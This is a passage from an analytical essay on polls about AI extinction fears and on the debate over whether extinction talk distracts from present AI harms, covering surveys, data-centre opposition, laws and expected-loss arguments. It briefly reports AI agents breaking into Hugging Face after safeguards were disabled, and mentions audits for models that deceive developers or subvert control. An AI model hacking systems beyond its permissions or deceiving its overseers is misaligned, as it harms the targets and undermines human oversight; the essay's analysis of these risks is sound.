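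The break-in may have made the difference by giving people a real event to picture, which would fit the research on availability. But the public had also become angrier about AI for other reasons, and Hubinger's support made the warning harder to dismiss. Luck may have played a part too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can start from something as trivial as who shares a post in its first hour, and it can spread true claims as easily as false ones. The view count is therefore good evidence that the warning got attention, but it isn't evidence about whether Coxon was right.

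### How afraid were people?

Quinnipiac published its poll three weeks after Coxon's post. In it, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 38% of all respondents were "very concerned". YouGov had asked 2,177 adults a similar question between 18 February and 1 March, and only 41% were concerned.

The two polls asked different questions, so the 32-point difference between their figures does not show that fear rose by that amount. YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac University Poll asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac's wording refers only to a possibility, so people who think extinction very unlikely can accept it much more easily than YouGov's.

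Two other polls show how easily wording can create an apparent trend. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In October, a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found that a third saw a "high risk" of extinction. The polls counted different answers, so the lower October figure doesn't mean that fear halved in a month.

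Poll answers about the likelihood of extinction also call for some caution. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked Americans how likely it was that each of several causes would wipe out humanity. While 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion. Given the answers about aliens, the 44% can't all be people who seriously expect AI to kill them.

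### Extinction compared with other AI risks

The October poll asked about several risks in the same way, which makes the answers easier to compare. The table shows the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each, as reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who saw a high risk |
| --- | --- |
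| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Extinction ranked well behind more immediate harms, as we would expect from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments two years earlier. Weeks of headlines about extinction hadn't put it at the top. The gap is hard to interpret precisely, though, because "high risk" can mean either that something is likely or that the danger is unacceptable. Many people would call a 10% chance of extinction very high, even if a 10% chance that a company will cut some jobs sounds low to them.

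In Quinnipiac's forced-choice question, 52% of people feared human misuse of AI more, and 33% feared autonomous agents more. This doesn't show whether people worry more about present harms or extinction, because the question compares two causes of harm, and either could produce large or small harms, now or later. Both options mentioned harm to humanity. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a plague, which could be an existential threat, would choose human misuse. Someone annoyed by an agent that deleted her files might choose autonomous agents.

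At least 25% of Quinnipiac's respondents must have held both concerns, since 73% were concerned about survival and 52% were more concerned about misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, in a month when most also worried about other things AI might do. People with both fears can support a policy that addresses both without deciding which is greater. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

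### Liberals, conservatives and the same news

National averages hide a political split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. In 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives.

If people had simply become more afraid as AI improved and more experts spoke out, concern should have risen in both groups, since conservatives had heard about the same experts and the same machines. Other polls show a similar gap between parties. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a survey from 18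 to 21 September.

This gap existed before the autumn's warnings. In the YouGov survey from February and March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end humanity. But politicians may have widened the gap. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in late September he appeared with the heads of several technology companies at the White House. Kahan's theory predicts that once people link a danger with one party, supporters of the other start to resist evidence of it, as happened with climate change. But opinions on AI haven't yet settled along party lines. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk Coxon described "scary as hell".

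### Fear for jobs

Fear about jobs also rose. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Gallup published this on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post, so readers might naturally suppose that his warning had also made workers fear for their jobs.

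Gallup interviewed workers from 3 to 24 August, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the poll. The interviews began after the Hugging Face break-in, but workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology had been growing for much longer. Only 13% of workers had this fear in 2017. Since then, the share had risen from 15% to 29% among workers with a college degree and from 10% to 25% among those without one. More than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 now had this fear, compared with about a fifth of older workers.

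Fear about AI and jobs in general had also grown before the break-in. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years before. The 71% figure comes from a survey conducted from 22 to 28 June, which Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also draws on.

71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 27% of workers feared for their own. The ABC News poll found a smaller gap, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 49% calling it bad for them personally. Some of these people may be right, since AI could destroy many jobs without affecting theirs. But the gap means that many people see job loss, which researchers usually count as a present harm, as something that will happen to others in the future. A poll would record Joan as worried about AI and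 jobs if she expected it to replace translators, even if she felt sure nobody would ever automate the buses.

### Why the polls can't show what the warnings did

Fear of extinction and fear for jobs both seem to have grown by 2026. One fear may have reinforced the other, but both could also have grown because AI systems became much more capable during these years. Someone who watches an AI system do a week of skilled work in an afternoon might reasonably become more worried about her job and about humanity, even if nobody had warned her about either.

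The polls can't rule out distraction either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that concern about job losses would have risen ten points in a year without warnings about extinction, but rose only seven because of them. A pollster would record the seven-point rise and might conclude that no distraction had happened. To detect the loss, we would need to know how much concern would have risen without the warnings, which polls can't measure.

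Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The break-in and Coxon's resignation both happened between the two polls, but the answers hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. This is some evidence that a summer of alarming news didn't transform people's general view of AI. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become terrified of extinction without changing her mind about how AI affects her day-to-day life.

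A survey under way on 8 September would be more useful. Researchers could compare people who answered on the 6th and 7th with people who answered on the 9th and 10th. Few other things would have changed in three days, so a sudden jump in fear of extinction, or drop in concern about fraud, would probably be due to Coxon's post and the coverage that followed. Questioning the same people before and after the post would be better still. The Gallup survey ended two weeks too early for this, and the YouGov survey of 18 to 21 September began ten days after the post.

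Even that design would measure only the first reaction to one warning. It also couldn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the break-in, because much of Coxon's credibility in September came from what people had learned in July.

### What voters put first

Public concern about AI looks much smaller when people rank it against other issues. In the poll of registered voters that Jain described, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

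A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in the top two. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% of voters who named AI make up between 5% and 6% of the 73% who didn't expect extinction. Rounding could move these numbers by a point or two. Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore hardly more likely to treat it as a top issue than voters who didn't.

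Those interviews took place between 29 May and 3 June, before the break-in. AI may have moved up the list afterwards, but not far. The economy was still the leading issue in the November midterm elections, and AI ranked well behind the cost of living in a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

AI's low rank probably understates concern about its present harms. A worker who fears that software will take her job could answer "jobs" or "the economy" when a pollster asks for her top issue, and a parent frightened by chatbots could answer "education" or "crime". Someone worried about extinction has no such alternative on the usual lists. If the 6% is misleading, it is more misleading about AI's effects on work than about existential threats. Issue rankings are also a risky way to compare concern about extinction with concern about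 present harms, because the latter is spread across half a dozen categories.

Wlezien's work suggests that a voter can think AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 and still name rent as the most important problem, because the rent is due sooner.

### Data centres

Americans have acted in large numbers on one AI issue, the enormous data centres that companies need to train and run AI systems. People who live near the proposed sites have fought them. Lichtenberg cites three separate opinion trackers, which all found that the public turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Americans had been split roughly evenly between supporting them, opposing them and having no firm view, but now a majority opposed them. By September, Gallup and YouGov polls found that at least 71% opposed a local data centre, more than opposed a local nuclear plant.

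That is almost the same as the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but the results have been very different. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a group that tracks the disputes. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it that summer.

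Part of the explanation is money. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity prices, a harm people can see on their monthly bills. A data centre also has an address, a developer and usually a local body that has to approve it, so residents who oppose one can attend the hearing with their neighbours and have a fair chance of winning. Supporters of the nuclear freeze had a similar local route when they put it to a vote at town meetings in Vermont, but no town holds a hearing on whether to build superintelligence.

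A count of blocked projects doesn't show how many people took part, and a few determined residents can delay a project for years. Some opponents may also have had extinction in mind when they objected to the noise or water use. Still, public opinion had turned against data centres months before the break-in and Coxon's resignation, so fear caused by those events can't have started the opposition. That fear didn't obviously weaken the opposition either. In October, after several weeks of heavy news coverage of extinction, the ABC News poll found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed one in their own community.

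## The argument that talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms

According to the distraction argument, people should talk less about AI extinction because such talk takes attention from AI's present harms. Residents can fight a data centre at a local hearing, but campaigners against biased software or AI fraud usually need time from journalists and legislators. Some of these campaigners think warnings about extinction are using up that time.

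The argument needs four premises:

1. Attention to AI's risks is limited in the place where the competition happens, such as a newspaper or a parliament.
2. Talk of extinction takes attention there that present harms would otherwise have received.
3. Because of this loss, people do less about present harms.
4. Talking about extinction has no benefit that outweighs the loss.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. Someone could accept the first three and still think extinction is likely enough to justify warning people about it, even if the warnings lead people to neglect some fraud.

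A topic can also receive more attention even as its share of attention falls. Suppose a legislative committee spends ten hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. After warnings about extinction, it spends sixteen hours a year on AI, including five on extinction. The share for present harms has fallen from 100% to 69%, but the time has risen from ten hours to eleven. The six extra hours on AI may have come from other subjects, such as farming. The warnings distracted the committee from present harms only if it would otherwise have spent more than eleven hours on them.

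### Who makes the argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential threats, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who objected to the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their statement. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they blame AI's harms on the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative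 labour practices.

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction followed in May. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were plainly urgent. It added that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres immediately if they believed their next systems might kill everyone.

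In June an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises the editorial's two complaints: that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to build AI, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.

Most of these critics asserted that attention was limited without saying why, but Blake Richards and three other researchers gave a reason in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. People and institutions can attend to only so much, and people take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. They were mainly worried about lost attention to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They thought that work on known harms would also reduce the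 risk of extinction.

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 revived the argument. Two days later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of warnings of extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. The science writer Philip Ball followed with *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), which lists fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes as dangers that urgently need laws. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher, who thinks claims about extinction may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not.

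Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes the version of this argument that is hardest to dismiss, because he doesn't deny the danger. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he says in Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. But he fears that if the panic is all about extinction, nobody will be able to discuss anything else. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he thinks AI is damaging schools but could also become a universal tutor. Even if public attention later returned to jobs, a year's delay could do lasting damage, because a company that has replaced its staff won't easily get them back.

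### Does present harm lose attention?

Hoes and Gilardi found that a few headlines about catastrophe didn't make people take present harms less seriously. Mollick and Ball could accept this, since their complaint is about what the press and politicians discuss.

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, looked for signs of distraction. The pause letter, the extinction statement and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had all made news that spring. If the distraction argument was right, people working on present harms should have struggled to get attention afterwards.

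Grunewald examined Google searches for 14 topics, including specific harms, critics such as Gebru and Bender, and the organisations they work with. He estimated how searches for each topic changed when searches about existential risk from AI rose by one standard deviation, controlling for general interest in AI. The table shows the changes for five of the topics, in standard deviations. The last column compares the period after the spring's warnings with the months between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings.

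| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Overall change after the warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |

Grunewald couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for ten of the 14 topics. Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, clearly gained. There were clear losses for AI ethics and copyright, though people also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. Critics of AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and several saw a sudden jump.

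The estimates assume that nothing except general interest in AI affected searches for both existential risk and the other topic, and Grunewald himself doubts this. The increases in the last column are also weak evidence, because ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI. Grunewald says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction, and he considers each part of his evidence weak. Still, the evidence counts against a large and immediate loss of attention to present harms.

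Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2023 reply about urgency, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, about both individual opinion and the groups that try to influence policy. He thinks campaigners on extinction and on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

News coverage didn't neglect present harms, at least before 2026. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined reporting in 27 countries and found that risks to society got the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks and unsafe content. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the amount of coverage varied between countries for every kind of AI risk except privacy and security,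 so coverage of extinction could crowd out other stories in one country's press and hardly affect another's.

A count of articles doesn't show which ones led the news. Coxon's warning led the news, and both studies came out before it. In September 2026 talk of extinction may well have pushed some stories about fraud off front pages, but it also gave critics a reason to write about present harms and editors a reason to publish their articles. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) appeared 16 days after Coxon's post and used the fear of a future catastrophe to introduce the damage AI is doing now. Marcus, however, spent much of his article explaining why AI won't kill everyone. Critics who think extinction is a fantasy still have to spend time saying so, though few of them mention this.

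### Research and money

Researchers on the two sides mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 as AI safety (such as deceptive systems and existential risk) or AI ethics (such as bias and other present harms). About 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Some of this would happen by chance. If three quarters of the researchers belonged to one field and everybody chose collaborators at random, 62.5% of collaborations would still be within a field (0.75² + 0.25²). But people in different fields were also further apart in the network of co-authors, so the divide seems real.

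Two fields can be divided without either taking the other's money, because they may get it from different places. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for Gebru's institute also rose. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate that spring's warnings, but the timing makes a collapse in funding unlikely.

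Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars. Even if he is right, most of that money wouldn't otherwise have gone to campaigns against biased software. Much of it came from donors in effective altruism, who would probably have spent it on pandemics or malaria. Talk of extinction is more likely to divert money from present harms at research councils that divide a fixed government budget.

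### Summits and laws

The argument is strongest when applied to international meetings. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) compares research on harms from large AI models with the agendas of some influential international initiatives, and describes a "visibility gap" between the wide range of harms in the research and the mostly hypothetical issues on those agendas. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits this description. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

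A gap of this kind does not show what officials would have discussed otherwise. The British organisers said that other international processes and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Climate summits similarly leave litter to town councils. This division of labour is reasonable if someone does deal with bias and misinformation.

Later summits offer a rough test of this argument, because extinction largely dropped off the agenda at the Paris summit in February 2025. Present harms gained some attention in the final declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI and discussed jobs and energy use. But the United States and Britain refused to sign it, and much of the publicity went to investment, including €109 billion that President Macron announced for France. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity,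 not AI safety. Part of the time once spent on extinction therefore went to promoting AI.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is about as close as an institution has come to openly dropping a present harm in favour of graver dangers. But the institute's narrower focus on security still covers some present harms. It also took on AI-enabled crime, including child sexual abuse images and fraud, both of which Ball lists.

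Governments have usually dealt with both concerns or neither. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed dangerous models along with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. In 2024 the European Union adopted an AI Act that bans some present uses of AI, such as social scoring, regulates others, such as hiring software, and adds duties for developers of the most powerful general models. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the developers' duties in August. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for hiring software and other high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Supporters of the distraction argument could cite this proposal, but the Commission said that technical standards weren't ready, and businesses had lobbied for more time.

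California has passed laws on both catastrophic risks and present harms. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that extinction talk hadn't captured politicians' attention. A year later Newsom signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks after that, he signed another that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The same day he vetoed a bill limiting employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, because he thought its requirements were too broad.

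Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks because he thought it could burden California's AI companies, and the bill on workplace software because he thought it could burden employers. Neither bill failed because he was preoccupied with the other kind of harm. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, after campaigners on child safety and campaigners on extinction had both opposed it. In fights like these, opponents of regulation threaten both groups' goals more than the groups threaten each other's.

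These examples are evidence against the prediction that a legislature that takes up one concern will drop the other. They can't show how many laws on present harms governments would have passed if no one had warned of extinction.

### Do AI companies gain from extinction talk?

Critics often add that talk of extinction serves AI companies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She says they lobby for self-regulation so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball writes that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand.

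This claim is separate from the distraction argument, since a company could attract investors with frightening talk while newspapers covered fraud as much as ever. It could also be true without anybody lying. Ball and Marcus both think Coxon and his colleagues sincerely believe their warnings.

Marcus says that investors put in billions more every time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have increased both investment and fear. That seems right for most of the money, since investors could see the product and its customers. A warning might still persuade some of them that AI will be powerful enough to be worth investing in.

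Jacobin says that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. Boasts about AI could have this effect, but warnings are less likely to, because a hospital that believes an AI system may disobey its makers has a good reason not to buy it.

Companies' behaviour towards regulation is more revealing. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems, and critics suspected he wanted to keep out smaller rivals. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which spared small companies by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If extinction talk were mainly a way to get convenient rules, more of the large companies should have welcomed that bill. Gebru's narrower point is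 better supported, because companies that prefer to police themselves have also resisted binding rules on catastrophes.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that powerful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played down the risks of their products. They also mention whistleblowers' complaints that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted people to talk about danger. The researchers are not neutral, though, since one of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

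Ball also complains about misplaced blame, which the four premises miss because they concern the amount of attention. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Readers of such reports could end up thinking about the agents' character when they should have been thinking about OpenAI's security. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a related argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both weaken the governance of AI. People who fear extinction should want accountability too, since a careless company is more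 likely to lose control of a dangerous system.

### The same argument in reverse

Some people who fear extinction complain instead that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophe. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a forum post that disputes its own title, says that calling extinction risk a distraction draws attention away from possible extinction. It also says that laws already cover many present harms, while few regulations deal with threats to everyone's survival. Others complain that campaigns against biased AI have made American conservatives suspicious of anything called AI safety.

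The evidence for this version is no worse than for the original. Existential risks were a small part of the news before 2026, and governments shifted their attention away from them in Paris. An analysis for Brookings supported that shift because resources were limited. It advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but also to understand the existential threat. Newsom criticised the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks partly because it ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

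The point about existing laws fits with what Gebru says. Fraud and discrimination are illegal in many countries whether or not anyone uses software to commit them. She wants the law to hold companies responsible, which takes investigators and court time more than new legislation. Protection against extinction mostly needs new rules. The two causes may therefore compete less than they seem to, because one depends more on courts and the other on legislatures. Mollick's concerns about work and schools are different, since few existing laws cover how employers introduce AI or how teachers use it.

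Anyone who uses either version of the argument must also compare what is lost with what is gained. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) criticised *Nature* for failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. If the risk of extinction is real, the journal advised its readers to stop discussing the most serious danger they face, but if the risk is negligible, attention to it is wasted even if it displaces nothing else.

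Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely extinction is. In a study of podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions about AI with pessimistic ones from different speakers. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about extinction, compared with 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about jobs can often both be right, for example if AI destroys some jobs and creates others. Grunewald came to think that people should stop arguing about distraction and argue about the size of the risks, because agreement on the risks would also settle the argument about distraction.

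### What experts worry about

A large study suggests that experts' concerns about AI are more scattered than the two camps usually assumed in the distraction argument, one worried about extinction and the other about present harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

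Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them over the next five years. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. It was followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Some of these risks could contribute to extinction, some are already happening, and for several both are true.

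The experts' estimates of catastrophe were similarly mixed. They thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they still put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. "Catastrophe" here included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a risk could count as catastrophic without threatening extinction.

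These results don't settle whether the risks compete for attention. Each expert may have picked three risks of the same kind, so there could still be two camps that the averages don't show. And 24 scattered concerns might compete for a legislature's time more than two would. But the study does make it harder to say which concerns are the distraction, because a cyberattack by AI agents is a crime today and might be a threat to humanity later.

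### Shared policies and real conflicts

Present harms can also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing AI could increase existential risks from other sources. For example, governments whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts may handle a nuclear crisis or a pandemic badly. If so, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on disinformation.

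Some policies would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. In a 2023 essay for Time, the researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan pointed out that audits had already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems subverting human control. They proposed a body to set safety standards, agencies to enforce them, and human oversight of critical decisions. They wanted companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and studying its effects on society. Saeri and colleagues add that a single AI model can help people write malware, spread disinformation and design weapons, so a developer who secures the model or filters its answers may reduce several risks at once.

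An AI audit helps with both present harms and extinction risk only if the auditors look for both. Testing whether hiring software discriminates against women requires job applications and knowledge of employment law, while testing whether a model can deceive its developers requires other skills and access to the model itself. A government could create one agency, staff it entirely with specialists in one of these areas, and claim to have dealt with both.

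Other choices involve a real conflict. Swoboda and colleagues accept some trade-offs, and give the example of cleaning bias and abuse out of training data, which may matter a great deal for present harms but, on some views of existential risk, does nothing to reduce that risk. Restrictions on publishing powerful models could keep them from people who want to build weapons, but would also leave more power with a few companies and make it harder for outsiders to check the models for bias. A pause in development would give everybody more time, but it wouldn't fix the software that courts and employers already use, and it would delay the tutor that Mollick hopes for.

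The sharpest conflicts would come from political bargains. A national government might offer to test the most powerful models for catastrophic risks if states gave up their laws on biased software. A campaigner who cared only about extinction might accept, and people wrongly rejected for jobs by that software would lose their legal protection. The two concerns also compete for staff. An inspector testing whether a model can help build a weapon has less time to check hiring software, though the government could avoid this conflict if it hired more inspectors.

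## When neglect of a distant danger is an error

Somebody has to decide how an AI inspector divides her week between dangerous models and hiring software. Joan also divides her time, though she has never thought of it as a decision. She spends her week on bus routes and drivers and none of it on extinction, which she thinks has a one in ten chance of happening this century. That could be a sensible judgement about where her time does the most good, but it could be a mistake if she ignores the danger only because nothing like it has happened before or because nobody she knows talks about it.

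### The expected-loss argument

The main argument for paying more attention to catastrophes compares dangers by expected loss, which is the harm a danger would do multiplied by its probability. It runs as follows:

1. There is a real chance of a catastrophe that kills most or all of humanity.
2. The harm would be so great that the expected loss is large even if the chance is small.
3. People could reduce the chance at a cost lower than the expected loss they would prevent.
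4. People should take precautions that prevent more expected loss than they cost.
5. They aren't yet taking all of these precautions.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, quantify these premises for the United States. They consider events that would kill at least five billion people, and use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

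For the third premise, they list precautions such as prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion in total over a decade and to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

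The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest number here. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but nobody can check either figure. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, then on their cautious assumptions the benefit would be smaller than the cost. They also count all of Ord's 10% for AI as deaths on this scale, but his figure covers any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include machines taking permanent control and leaving most people alive.

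### Where another hour does most good

Even if all five premises are true, how much attention we should give a danger depends on how much harm the next hour of attention would prevent, not on the size of the danger. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but an hour spent worrying about this today prevents nothing.

Money spent on preventing one danger also can't be spent on preventing another. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that even if preventing each of several catastrophes is worth its cost, a society shouldn't necessarily prevent them all. For example, a country might reasonably give up a fifth of its income to prevent any one of six catastrophes, but it can't give up that much for each of them, because the total would exceed its income.

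Suppose a legislative committee has 100 hours a year to divide between AI fraud and AI extinction. Each extra hour on a subject helps less than the one before, because the committee hears the most useful witnesses first. We can represent this with logarithms, which rise more and more slowly. If the committee spends x hours on fraud and the rest on extinction, the total benefit is

B = a·ln(x) + b·ln(100 − x)

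The weights a and b show how much good the committee's attention does on each subject. They combine how bad the problem is with how much the committee can do about it, so a terrible problem can have a low weight. One more hour on fraud adds about a/x, and one more on extinction adds about b/(100 − x). If these differ, the committee can gain by moving an hour from one subject to the other. The best split therefore makes them equal, which gives

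x = 100a / (a + b)

Suppose fraud has a weight of 3, because the committee knows how to write laws against it, and extinction has a weight of 1. These weights are invented, and someone who thinks extinction is easier to prevent could swap them. With the weights as given, the committee should spend 75 hours on fraud and 25 on extinction, at which point another hour on either would add 0.04. Both subjects get some time because, under this formula, the first few hours on a neglected subject add more than the last few on a popular one.

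The answer also depends on how others spend their time. If other bodies already spend 300 hours on fraud and nobody else works on extinction, the committee should give all 100 of its hours to extinction, even though extinction has the lower weight. So an institution can be right to ignore a serious problem that others are handling well.

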